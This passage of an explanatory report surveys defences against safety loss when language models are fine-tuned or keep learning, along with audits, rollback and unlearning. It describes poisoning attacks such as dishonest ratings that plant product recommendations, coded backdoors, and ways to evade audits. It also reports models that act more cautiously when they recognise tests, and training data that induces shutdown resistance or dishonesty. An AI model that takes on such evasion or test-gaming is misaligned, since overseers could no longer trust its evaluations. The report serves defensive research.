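| MagMax | 16.0% | Not tested | 22.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | Not tested | 23.8% |

Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the model's weights, did worst on the mathematics data. On code, it reduced harmful compliance to 9 percent, but the model solved only 8.5 percent of programming problems instead of 20.7 percent. A-GEM did well except when the customer's data included harmful examples, which conflict directly with the stored refusals.

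LwF's apparent resistance to poisoned data is doubtful. For each of the three tasks, the paper reports the same harmful compliance rate for LwF on benign and poisoned data, which looks like a copying error. When harmful examples made up 20 percent of the data, LwF's rate jumped to 56 percent. The rate for distillation with replay stayed below 5 percent even when harmful examples made up 30 percent.

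Two existing methods that use safety data also limited the effect of the poisoned data. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the mathematics data kept harmful compliance at 5.8 percent, and Lisa, which alternates between safety training and task training, kept it at 1.8 percent. Over-refusal was 18 percent with Lisa and 14 percent with distillation, compared with 1 percent for the unprotected model. Without the original model's rate, it is hard to tell how much over-refusal the methods added.

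### Limiting the direction of weight changes

SafeLoRA, which Chia-Yi Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2024, edits the adapter after training. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, explain the calculation. For each weight table, the developer subtracts the pretrained weights from the chat model's weights to get V, a record of how alignment changed the model. The developer then computes

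C = VV′ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. If the cosine similarity between an adapter's update ΔW and CΔW is below a threshold, SafeLoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW. The idea is to keep the part of an update that lies along the directions in which alignment moved the weights.

The formula has two weaknesses. An update and its exact reverse get the same similarity score, so the test cannot distinguish a change that strengthens alignment from one that undoes it. C can shrink an update as well as redirect it. If V consisted of two perpendicular directions of size 0.1 each, an update lying entirely along them would keep its direction but shrink to 7 percent of its length.

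Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied SafeLoRA to their unprotected models. With a threshold of 0.5, it reduced Llama's harmful compliance from 38 to 20 percent and raised over-refusal from 11 to 44 percent, moving both rates a little over halfway back to the original model's. It did not help Mistral at that threshold. In one task order, a threshold of 1.0, which replaces every update, brought Mistral's harmful compliance close to the original rate. The researchers didn't measure task performance, so SafeLoRA may simply have removed much of what the models had learned. In Alssum and colleagues' test on film reviews mixed with harmful examples, SafeLoRA left harmful compliance at 72 percent.

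*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach, trying to keep updates out of the directions that matter for safety. It finds those directions from the Fisher information on 500 safety examples. About eight directions per layer account for 90 percent of the total. During training, it removes the part of each task gradient that lies along them, less strictly in layers that matter less for safety. It also penalizes divergence from the previous model on the safety examples, which is a form of distillation.

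After each new domain, SafeAnchor measures refusals on 200 harmful requests and runs a short round of replay if refusals have fallen by more than 5 percent. It also recalculates the protected directions, because Springer and colleagues argued that an update that starts outside them can later curve into them. Skipping the recalculation lowered the final safety score by 5 points.

Guo, Wu and Yiu trained a Llama-2 chat model on medicine, law and code in turn. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 without protection and to 85.2 with SafeAnchor. SafeAnchor lowered the model's average score on the new domains by only 1.3 points. Most of the protection came from restricting the gradients, while the divergence penalty and the triggered replay added about 1.5 points each. After two more domains, finance and science, the safety score was 24.9 without protection and 81.6 with SafeAnchor.

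These scores need replication. They average refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias, and the paper gives no over-refusal rate. A starting score of 91.4 would require at least 74 percent on the truthfulness benchmark, even with perfect results on the other two parts. Bach and colleagues' newer models mostly scored around 40 percent on that benchmark after fine-tuning, though the two teams may have used different versions of it.

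### Replay examples that the model writes

Companies rarely publish their safety training data, so a customer who downloads a model usually can't include the original examples when fine-tuning it. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) has the model generate substitutes. The researchers prompt it for the kinds of requests it refuses, across 38 subjects such as weapons and privacy, and discard duplicates and irrelevant results. The model answers the remaining requests, a separate safety classifier checks the answers, and the model replaces any unsafe ones with refusals. These examples make up 10 percent of the fine-tuning data.

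On average across five tasks, this reduced Llama 3's share of unsafe answers from 6.3 to 0.6 percent, and Mistral's from 45.5 to 13.7 percent. OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose developer published the original safety data, so the model's own examples could be compared directly with the originals. Its share of unsafe answers was 0.5 percent with its own examples and 0.6 percent with the originals.

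Most of Llama's improvement came from the new refusals. Replaying its own answers without correction left 5.9 percent of answers unsafe, and replaying only the safe ones left 5.0 percent. Distillation and supplied answers differ in a similar way. Copying the original model roughly preserves its behavior, while training on new refusals can make the model refuse more than the original did, and may make it refuse too much. Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, and they count help with a murder scene for a crime novel among the answers that needed correcting.

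Public safety data can be a poor substitute. When Fang and colleagues mixed in examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset, Llama's share of unsafe answers rose to 31.6 percent, even though they had first removed the examples labelled unsafe. Guo, Wu and Yiu used the same dataset for the replay method they compared with SafeAnchor. The replay method's safety score was only 64.8, and better examples might have narrowed SafeAnchor's lead.

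More replay can also make a model less safe. After training on mathematics, Llama gave unsafe answers to 0.9 percent of one set of requests when replay made up 10 percent of the training data, and to 8.1 percent when it made up 30 percent.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's distillation compared the two models on stored answers, but developers can also compare them on answers written by the model being trained. According to *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), this lowered both harmfulness and over-refusal compared with imitating fixed safe answers. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that a model trained for safety this way lost less of that safety in later mathematics training. Learning from the teacher's answers instead could leave a model more fragile than ordinary safety training did. Both studies concern safety training before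 an update, so developers would still need to test the method during one.

### Dropping examples and merging weights

Bach and colleagues used their finding about large-gradient examples to build a filter. In each batch, the filter excludes examples with unusually high or low losses, calculates the gradients of the rest, and selects the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size. Over four successive tasks, training only on the selected examples reduced average harmful compliance from 37 to 10 percent in Qwen2.5 and from 44 to 18 percent in Llama-3.1. Training on a random fifth gave 31 percent in Qwen and 32 percent in Llama, so using less data explains part of the gain, especially in Llama.

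The filter needs no safety data, but it may remove examples that teach what a customer wants. Many of the large-gradient examples had short answers, so a pharmacy that wants brief answers would have trouble teaching its assistant to give them from the remaining examples.

Djuhera and colleagues' SafeMERGE repairs a model's weights after training. It uses SafeLoRA's similarity test to pick suspect layers, then averages each one with the same layer of an adapter trained on safety examples. In a Llama-3.1 model trained on mathematics, SafeMERGE reduced harmful compliance from 28 to 9 percent, compared with 15 percent for SafeLoRA, without lowering the mathematics score. When the researchers instead picked layers by how far their weights had moved, harmful compliance was 17 percent and the mathematics score fell from 78 to 42 percent. The similarity test therefore seems useful for choosing layers,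 even though it ignores whether an update strengthens or reverses alignment.

The choice of older model to merge with also matters. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that merging chat models with their pretrained versions lowered their safety scores on a toxicity test. Merging with the version in service before the update would avoid mixing in a model that never had safety training.

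### Comparing the methods

The rates below come from different models and tests, so they show each method's effect in its own experiment but cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Harmful compliance, without and with the method | Over-refusal with the method | New-task performance | Extra cost | Safety data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of supplied answers | 70% → 1% (Mistral) | 66%, original 13% | Similar | About 10% more training steps | 500 examples |
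| Distillation with replay | 70% → 47% (Mistral) | 18%, original 13% | Similar | About 10% more steps, plus the original's logits | 500 examples |
| SafeLoRA | 38% → 20% (Llama 3) | 44%, original 72% | Not measured in this test | No retraining | None, but needs the pretrained weights |
| SafeAnchor | Safety score 44 → 85 (Llama 2) | Not measured | 1.3 points lower | About 30% more time | 500 examples and 200 test requests |
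| GR-SAP | 6% → 0.6% (Llama 3) | Not measured | Similar | 13 minutes on one processor to write the examples | None |
| Dropping examples | 37% → 10% (Qwen2.5) | Not measured | Slightly higher | 51% more computing | None |
| SafeMERGE | 28% → 9% (Llama 3.1) | Not measured | Similar | One reusable safety adapter | 100 to 2,500 examples |

The best method can't be identified without the missing over-refusal rates. If Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had measured only harmful compliance and task performance, supplied answers would look clearly best on Mistral. GR-SAP and SafeMERGE also train on new refusals, so their low harmful compliance rates may come with similar over-refusal.

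Distillation looks like the better choice for a developer whose current model already refuses well without being too cautious, because it changes the model the least. If the current model answers too many harmful requests, the developer will need new refusals, along with harmless requests that sound similar to the harmful ones. A customer with no safety data has fewer options, but could have the model write its own examples or drop risky examples.

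### Untested conditions

The experiments in the table used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the longest sequence had five updates. With SafeAnchor, the safety score fell by about two points per update. At that rate, twelve monthly updates would lower it by about 24 points, and a product updated every few hours would go through that many updates within days. Guo, Wu and Yiu also warn that a long sequence could eventually leave the model no directions in which it can still learn.

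The experiments used fixed sets of example answers, whereas live feedback can reward a model for complying with requests it should refuse. Williams and colleagues found that safety data did little to counter such a reward. Distillation might work better, because it penalizes any departure from the original model's behaviour on the stored requests. But users will find ways of asking that are not among the stored requests, and the reward would still apply to those.

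The researchers also didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence. Alssum and colleagues' poisoned examples were openly harmful. Guo, Wu and Yiu did attack their finished models by adding optimized text to harmful requests, and the model trained with SafeAnchor refused 78 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the unprotected model. But they ran the optimization for only 20 steps instead of the usual 500, and they didn't attack the update itself. An attacker who wanted to steer the update could choose a subject that safety data don't cover. For example, the supplement company's claim about blood pressure involves no harmful request, so a buffer of refusals wouldn't contradict it.

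## Audits that look for harm in an updated model

No training method guarantees that an update is safe, so developers also need to check for harm. If the health assistant's developer is preparing an April version from three months of conversations and ratings, it can examine the data before training, the new model before release, and users' conversations afterwards. Problems are cheapest to fix in the data, before the developer has paid for training, but they are hardest to recognise there.

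### Screening the data

The simplest checks remove conversations with openly harmful content and limit how many ratings each account can contribute. In the poisoning experiments by Hilel and colleagues and by Souly and colleagues, success depended mostly on the number of bad examples, so the limit should be a fixed number rather than a share of the data. With a limit of five ratings per account, an attacker who needs 200 has to run 40 accounts. A limit of 0.01 percent of all ratings would allow five per account in a set of 50,000 but 200 in a set of two million, where the attacker would need only one account. Neither team tested a per-account limit, and it would not address honest users who reward bad answers.

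Training data that look ordinary can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, which is a harder problem than removing openly harmful content. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested whether experts can predict these changes. They showed 21 machine-learning researchers small sets of ordinary-looking training examples and asked which of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed, each set would induce. In 63 percent of trials, the researchers named a behaviour that the set did induce. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, because many sets induced several behaviours.

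A version of GPT-5.6 scored 86 percent on the same sets, but an auditor who always answered that a set made a model more likely to resist shutdown would have scored about 67 percent, because that share of the sets did. On the stricter measure of naming the one behaviour each set was meant to induce, the model scored 57 percent, compared with 21 percent for the researchers and 12.5 percent for guessing. Language models therefore seem much better than people at this kind of screening, though they still miss a lot.

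These artificial datasets had about 150 examples each, and their effects were often modest, so they don't show how common the problem is in real feedback. But it does occur in products. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model more dishonest, which came to light only after deployment.

A developer could also train a small model on the data first and test that. Ye and colleagues found that 72 percent of the datasets that changed a model with 1.7 billion parameters had the same effect on all five other models they tried, the largest with 14 billion. This test would miss effects that appear only in larger models. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) also tries to predict biased or unsafe behaviour before training, using data that had already passed keyword and semantic screening by people and language models.

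### Scoring examples by the traits they would teach

Another approach uses the model's internal states to score each training example. In Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in those states that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. An example should teach a trait only if its answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer would. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the score as

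v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the trait's direction, x is the request, y is the training answer, y′ is the current model's answer, and a is the model's average internal state while reading the text. Suppose two flattering answers both measure 2.1 along the sycophancy direction. If the health assistant's own answers to those requests measure 1.9 and 0.3, the examples score the differences, 0.2 and 1.8. Training on the second example would teach the assistant far more flattery. A faster method leaves out the model's own answer and would give both examples the same score.

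Kowal and colleagues tested these scores on datasets in which half the examples were benign and half were bad, such as false medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the trained models much less malicious or sycophantic. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, or 57 with the faster method, compared with almost 20 minutes for influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how each example would change the model. But the scores became unreliable when the training data looked nothing like the behaviour of interest. With mathematics problems that contained mistakes, the faster method sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

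Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) is the most relevant test for user ratings because it used real preference data that nobody had poisoned. Preference tuning had made the open model OLMo 2 7B comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse, if they also specified a format, such as a word limit. The researchers took the difference between the model's internal states for the new, harmful answers and for the old refusals. They then searched 378,000 preference pairs for those whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same way.

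Many of the top-ranked pairs seemed to have the wrong answer marked as better. Removing 30,000 pairs and training again reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 percent without increasing over-refusal. Swapping the labels on the same pairs reduced it by 78 percent but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Once the researchers had built the probe, a full search cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that read every pair. However, the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for because they had compared the model before and after training, so the method is better suited to tracing a known problem than to discovering a new one.

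Filtering can also fail when a behaviour doesn't depend on a small set of examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 ordinary examples and chose seven behaviours that appeared after training, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10 percent for each behaviour and trained again. For nearly every behaviour, this worked no better than removing examples at random. The model still produced "your feelings are valid" after filtering, although fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples contained anything like that phrase.

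Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had these habits as part of a general assistant persona, which almost any chat data would bring out. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits, but not refusal. Removing the examples that scores had flagged reduced refusal, and adding flagged examples to the coding data restored it.

Their filters also worked well on data they had planted. In a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 benign ones, a language model removed 97 percent of the bad examples, and broad misalignment fell from 19 percent to zero. Together with Goodfire's result, this suggests that screening is more useful for protecting refusals than for preventing sycophancy, because a model might still learn to flatter users after a developer removed every openly flattering answer.

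### Searching for planted content

An audit of the finished model doesn't depend on recognising the bad data. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) designed one for attacks that make a model insert content the attacker has chosen whenever it performs a certain task. The supplement company's attack on blood pressure advice would be an example. The auditor doesn't know the task or the content, but can query the model as it was before and after the update.

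To find the affected task, the auditor first gives the old and updated models the same prompts from 141 candidate tasks and measures how much their next-token probabilities differ. The three tasks with the largest average differences go on to the second stage. There the auditor collects 90 answers per task from the updated model and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60 percent of them but in none of the old model's answers. At this threshold, the audit would report an updated assistant that named the company's pill in 70 of 90 answers about blood pressure, but not one that named it in 45.

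Sun and colleagues tried this on 216 models that they had poisoned with 10 to 50 examples each, alongside 1,000 benign ones. The audit identified the right task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. Many of the others had barely learned the attacker's content. Among the 53 Llama models that produced this content in at least 60 percent of answers, the audit identified the right task for 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. If it had skipped the first stage and searched all 141 tasks, it would have flagged 21 of the 30, because with so many tasks some harmless phrase usually passes the threshold.

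The audit did less well when conditions changed:

- When benign training covered 40 or 100 of the candidate tasks instead of 20, the right task often dropped out of the top three. The audit then named it for at most 2 of 12 models, compared with 8 before. Checking ten tasks instead of three restored the 8, at about three times the cost.
- When the attacked task wasn't among the candidates, the audit passed 100 of 108 poisoned models as clean.
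- When the test prompts used different wording from the poisoned examples, correct reports fell from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks themselves became weaker.

Sun and colleagues also considered attackers who know how the audit works. They trained 12 models to express the planted content in varied wording, so that no phrase would recur often. Varying the wording weakened every attack, and the audit caught both models in which the attack still succeeded. But an earlier attack that rotated among five names for the same thing stayed effective and escaped detection. An attacker can also plant content that the old model already uses. On a verse-writing task, the audit missed two of three successful attacks that planted the word "Birds".

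If an assistant learns from feedback, comparing each update only with the version before it can miss an earlier attack. If an attack entered in March, the company's pill would appear in both the March and April versions, so comparing the two would not flag it. The developer should therefore also compare each update with an older version it trusts. The method searches for repeated phrases, so it isn't designed to find weaker refusals or flattery, which can take many different forms.

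### AI agents as auditors

A language model with suitable tools can choose what to look for in an audit. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a customer's training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. It could read examples, query both models, run code, and run a test of 330 harmful requests, which it could adapt to whatever it suspected. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

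The researchers ran 20 audits on each of 13 models, eight produced by known attacks and five by benign fine-tuning. With all its tools, the agent detected the attack in 56.2 percent of the audits of attacked models, at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of the audits of benign models. It learned two secret codes from the training data, asked harmful questions in code and decoded the answers. The fixed test of harmful requests, used alone, detected the attack in 19.4 percent, since many of the attacked models misbehave only in response to a particular cue.

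The 56.2 percent detection rate comes with a 1 percent false alarm rate, which is just one of the 100 audits of benign models. If the threshold were strict enough to avoid that false alarm, detection would fall to 6.2 percent. A second agent that reviewed ten separate audits was more reliable, catching 49.4 percent of attacks with no false alarms. Agents at both levels could only read the data and question the models.

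When attacks are rare, even a 1 percent false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged jobs are harmless. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and ten are malicious. The agent would catch five or six of those and wrongly flag about 100 others, so only about one flagged job in 19 would be an attack. A provider could use the agent to choose jobs for closer inspection, but not to reject customers automatically.

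Egler and colleagues report that the agent sometimes found weakened refusals in models labelled benign, so some of the false alarms were partly justified. A provider trying to identify malicious customers would count these as errors, but the health assistant's developer wants an audit to catch any harm from an update, whatever its cause. The experiment doesn't measure how reliably agents find such accidental damage.

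### Probes as an early check

Developers can also run frozen probes, fitted to an earlier version, on every new checkpoint. This takes little work because the model only has to read a few hundred requests, and nobody has to judge its answers. The position of the probe is crucial. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, readings just before the answer fell along with refusals, but readings at the end of the request stayed intact, so an audit based on them would have passed every damaged model.

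The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that checks on a model's internals will give warning before its behaviour changes much. Cao and colleagues' measurements offer some support for this. Early in training, the internal reading taken before the answer had already undergone about nine tenths of its eventual drop, while harmful compliance had undergone less than half of its eventual rise. But internal measurements aren't always more sensitive than behaviour. Sun and colleagues found that the attacked task ranked in the top three for 73 of 108 models when they compared next-token probabilities, but for at most 29 when they compared internal states.

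More thorough internal audits are slow. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) estimates that a full audit with persona vectors takes about 13 GPU-hours (hours of work for one specialised processor) per trait. Auditing fifty traits would take 650 GPU-hours, so a developer releasing a checkpoint every five hours would need 130 processors just for the audits. A quicker screen that only scores the model's ordinary answers to 20 to 40 prompts matched the full audit on about 90 percent of traits.

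### Comparing the new version with the old

Before release, the developer can give the old and updated versions the same tests and compare the results test by test, because an overall safety score can hide a decline. Suppose the updated assistant matches the old one on most tests and gives less unsafe advice, but more often fails to mention that it couldn't open a document the user asked it to check. Its average score might improve even though it misleads users more often in that situation.

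The comparison also depends on the models behaving in tests as they do elsewhere. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model learning from its users might come to recognise questions that look like tests and answer them more cautiously. If a new version recognises more tests than the old one, its scores will make it look safer than it is.

Comparisons also miss small changes if they use too few requests. Suppose the health assistant's true harmful compliance rate rises from 2 to 4 percent, and the developer tests each version on 240 harmful requests. On average, the old version will answer about 5 and the new one about 10. But if the old version answered 5, the new one would have to answer at least 14 for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level in a standard test. Because both counts vary by chance, the developer would miss the rise in about three comparisons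 out of four. In about one comparison out of eight, the new version would answer no more harmful requests than the old one.

| Requests per version | Chance of missing a rise from 2% to 4% |
|---|---|
| 240 | 75% |
| 500 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 4% |

These figures assume that the two sets of results are independent. Using the same 240 requests for both versions helps somewhat, because the developer can look only at the requests where the versions differ. But even if only the new version answered every one of those requests, the comparison would still miss the rise about 65 percent of the time.

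A test with 240 requests is enough to detect large changes. For example, it would have a 96 percent chance of catching a rise in harmful answers from 2 to 10 percent. Smaller changes can still matter in a popular product. If users send the assistant 50,000 harmful requests a month, a rise of two percentage points means 1,000 more harmful answers.

Frequent updates also produce false alarms. A developer who ran this test on a new checkpoint every five hours would make about 34 comparisons a week. If each had a 2.5 percent chance of showing a significant rise when nothing had changed, the developer would get nearly one false alarm a week. Rerunning the test with new requests whenever it shows a rise would remove most of these. Combining results from several checkpoints would make small rises easier to detect, as long as the developer compares every checkpoint with the same baseline.

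### Trial groups and monitoring after release

A developer can next release the update to a small share of users. This exposes it to requests that testers didn't think of, but the trial has to be large enough to catch rare failures. If a harmful failure occurs on average once in 10,000 conversations, a trial of 5,000 conversations has a 39 percent chance of including at least one, and a trial of 30,000 has a 95 percent chance. Someone also has to recognise the failure.

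An audit can also miss harm if it measures users' approval, which flattery can raise. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update relied on signs of approval. A better trial of the health assistant would have reviewers read a random sample of its conversations and a second sample from users who seem dependent on it. Williams and colleagues' simulated model harmed only the 2 percent of users who were easy to influence, so average ratings would hardly have changed.

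Monitoring after a full release can catch problems that the trial missed. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping detailed logs of deployed systems so that operators can detect and investigate attacks, though the paper does not test such monitoring. The threats they list include manipulation of the feedback channel, compromise of the system that delivers model updates, and gradual drift caused by feedback loops.

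Monitors can also go out of date. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, note that developers calibrate monitors on the version they released. A monitor tuned to the March assistant's typical failures may miss a new kind of failure in April, for the same reason the March tests did.

### Why an audit can expire

All these checks require the model to stay the same long enough to be examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that a model that learns continuously from its users does not meet this requirement. For example, evaluators might find that a coding assistant knows little about exploiting software flaws. If it then learns for six months from security researchers who discuss such flaws for good reasons, the evaluators' report no longer describes its capabilities, even though nobody attacked the model.

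If developers or auditors test a model continuously as it is updated, the tests could become part of what it learns from, and it might learn to pass them instead of learning to be safe. A developer can reduce this risk by excluding its own test conversations from training. Excluding those of outside auditors who use ordinary accounts is harder, since the developer may not know which conversations are theirs.

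The argument is weaker for most current products because their shared model changes only through releases. Each release has fixed weights, so the developer can test every one and replace the outdated audit, as Cursor does automatically with the checkpoints it produces every five hours. But frequent releases leave less time for slower checks, such as human review and longer trials.

The argument is much stronger for models that learn separately for each user. If a million people each had their own adapter, testing every adapter once with 240 requests would require generating and judging 240 million answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test such systems after every change. They propose that evaluators study how a system's behavior could change as it learns, as well as how it behaves when tested.

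For this they suggest sandboxes in which a system learns from long interactions with real or simulated users. Evaluators would pause the learning at intervals, test the system and resume. They could then use the records to train monitors that forecast how a deployed copy will change. Williams and colleagues did something close to this when they trained a model on simulated users for several rounds and watched harmful behaviour grow. The forecasting monitors are mostly untried. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one early example, which predicts how a model's behaviour shifts within a single conversation, where the weights don't change.

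They also explain why forecasts may fail. In some systems, such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting point grow until prediction becomes impossible. Others can settle into any of several stable patterns, and a sandbox might never reach the harmful one. For example, two copies of the health assistant could meet almost the same users, and only one might end up encouraging people to skip their medicine. A single such pair would prove that this can happen, but testing can't rule it out, however many copies behave well. It is not yet known whether real assistants behave this way.

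### Proposals for models that keep learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limits on drift, update logs, separate stable components and continuous certification, but describes none of them as fully developed. Signed provenance would give each checkpoint a digital signature and a record of the data and code that produced it. Parts of some of these ideas already exist in experiments or ordinary software.

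| Proposal | How it would work | What has been tried |
|---|---|---|
| Drift limits | Too large a change from the audited version triggers new tests | SafeAnchor tested refusals after each new domain and ran a repair if they fell by more than 5 percent |
| Update logs | The developer records what each update learned from | Goodfire traced a harmful behaviour to particular preference pairs, using public data and checkpoints |
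| Signed provenance | A signature shows that nobody has altered an approved checkpoint or its record | Signatures are common for ordinary software, but none of the experiments above tested them on model updates |
| Separate stable components | Safety behaviour sits in a part that users' feedback cannot change | Freezing the original weights and training only adapters did not protect refusals |
| Continuous certification | Regulators monitor the model's behaviour throughout its use | Only proposed |
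| Gated learning and circuit-breakers | Learning stops after a set amount of experience, or when monitors lose the ability to predict the model | Only proposed |

A developer that sets a drift limit should measure drift on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them, because refusals can weaken a lot while the total change in the weights, or in answers to ordinary questions, stays small. It should use enough requests of each kind to detect the changes it cares about. SafeAnchor's check used 200 requests, which is too few to detect a small decline reliably.

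Update logs look more promising, because an investigator can't trace a problem to data that the developer deleted or never linked to a model version. But logs of users' conversations contain private information, especially for a health assistant, so keeping them for years puts users' privacy at risk. Signed provenance would help if someone replaced a checkpoint between testing and release. It wouldn't protect against dishonest ratings, because the developer would sign a model trained on them like any other.

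Adapters don't provide real separation. A separate safety filter comes closer, because training the assistant doesn't change it. But Huang and colleagues showed that attackers can poison a filter that learns from new attacks. Without that learning, the filter will gradually become less effective as attackers change their methods.

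## Rollback, repair and rules for updates

When an audit or a complaint reveals a harmful update, the developer can return the service to an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the health assistant's developer releases a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor can. After ten days, the developer discovers that the supplement company's dishonest ratings have made the assistant recommend the company's pills for high blood pressure. By then it has released 48 checkpoints, any of which could have introduced the fault.

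### What a rollback requires

A developer can roll back a model only to a checkpoint it has kept. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 48 checkpoints need about 96 terabytes, a minor expense for a company that trains models of that size. A developer who kept only the last ten checkpoints could go back about two days. To resume training from an old checkpoint, the developer also needs the optimizer's state, the running averages that set the size of each training step. These can take up several times as much space as the weights.

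The developer also has to know which version is good. If the fault persists once it appears, the developer can find the first bad checkpoint of the 48 in at most six tests, by testing the 24th and then the middle of whichever half must contain the change. With 2,000 questions per test, that means judging 12,000 answers instead of the 96,000 needed to test every checkpoint. However, one misleading result can send the search into the wrong half, and some faults have no clear starting point. If flattery increases slightly with every update, for example, the developer has to decide how much is acceptable. An old version's original test results may not help, because those tests probably didn't cover this fault.

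The developer also has to decide what triggers a rollback. It could set a rule in advance, such as rolling back whenever harmful compliance exceeds 4 percent on 2,000 requests, but the supplement company's pills would never trigger that rule. Zhang and colleagues point out that faults in ordinary software usually have recognisable symptoms, whereas attacks on language models tend to cause context-dependent failures that standard measures miss. Someone therefore needs the authority to order a rollback based on complaints or expert judgment, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

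Finally, the old version has to work with whatever has changed since it was replaced, such as the assistant's tools and standing instructions. OpenAI spread its rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A service that releases a checkpoint every five hours would release four or five more in that time, so its developer must also stop training, or the next release will bring the fault back.

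Stored checkpoints need protection too, because an attacker who altered one could compromise the system again when operators roll back to it. Zhang and colleagues include attacks on model repositories in their list of threats.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring the weights doesn't remove the dishonest ratings from the developer's data. If they stay there, the next training run may teach the assistant to recommend the pills again. Even if the developer deleted the ratings, a reward model already trained on them would still give high scores to answers that recommend the pills. The faulty version may also have saved notes about users in the assistant's memory, for example that a user has agreed to try the pills, and the restored version will read those notes.

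If the developer used the assistant's answers to train a smaller model for phones, that model may have the same fault and needs its own audit. Searching its training data for the pill's name may not be enough, since Draganov and colleagues found that a model can pass on an attitude toward something through answers that never mention it.

If the pharmacy chain fine-tuned its own copy during the ten days, that copy keeps running on the faulty weights until someone replaces them. If the chain trained an adapter, the provider could attach it to the restored model, but the adapter was fitted to the faulty weights, so the combination would need testing. The developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded and can only publish a warning and a corrected version.

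A rollback also discards what the model learned correctly. Suppose the 48 updates had reduced dangerous errors about doses from four to two per thousand answers. If the assistant answers 100,000 such questions a day, rolling back would cause about 200 more dangerous errors every day. The developer would have to weigh those errors against the harm from the pills, and might do better to block advice about supplements for a few days while it repairs the current model.

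The developer also cannot simply remove the bad conversations from the ten days and train the restored model on the rest. Later checkpoints produced those answers, so training the restored model on them is more likely to overshoot than training it on its own answers.

### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct repair starts from the last good checkpoint and repeats the later training without the suspect data. This takes far less compute than training from the beginning, but its success depends on how well the developer identifies the bad data. When Goodfire removed 30,000 suspect preference pairs and trained again, more than a third of the harmful behaviour remained.

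If the number of poisoned examples determines whether an attack works, the developer needs to know how many are left, and the percentage found is a poor measure of success. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few and 250 were enough. If an attacker plants 250 and the developer finds and removes 60 percent, the remaining 100 may be harmless. If the attacker plants 1,000, removing 60 percent leaves 400, which may still be enough. These thresholds come from training models from scratch on documents, so they can't be applied directly to ratings.

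### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without repeating the training. In one common method, the developer continues training to minimise

L(keep) − λ L(forget)

The first term keeps the model good at what it should remember. The second pushes it away from the answers in the bad examples, and λ sets how strongly. If λ is too large, the model also starts to lose its other abilities.

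In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Shashwat Goel and colleagues studied the case where a developer knows only some of the bad data. They trained image classifiers on manipulated examples and gave each unlearning method only part of them. Most methods failed unless they received most of the manipulated data. Retraining from scratch without the known examples failed in the same way, because the model learned the same thing again from the undiscovered ones.

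Selective synaptic dampening had limited success when given a small share of the bad data. It compares each weight's Fisher information on the known bad examples with that on the training data as a whole, then shrinks the weights that matter much more to the bad examples. If a weight's Fisher information is 50 on the bad examples and 1 overall, the method might shrink that weight to a fiftieth of its size. This can work when all the poison depends on the same few weights, as with a backdoor that responds to one trigger pattern. The method did little against swapped labels, which are closer to what dishonest raters produce.

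Developers may be unable to undo the effects of bad data even when they know exactly which examples are bad. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several unlearning methods. Even when given the poisoned examples and ample computing power, the methods failed to undo several kinds of poisoning in image classifiers and language models.

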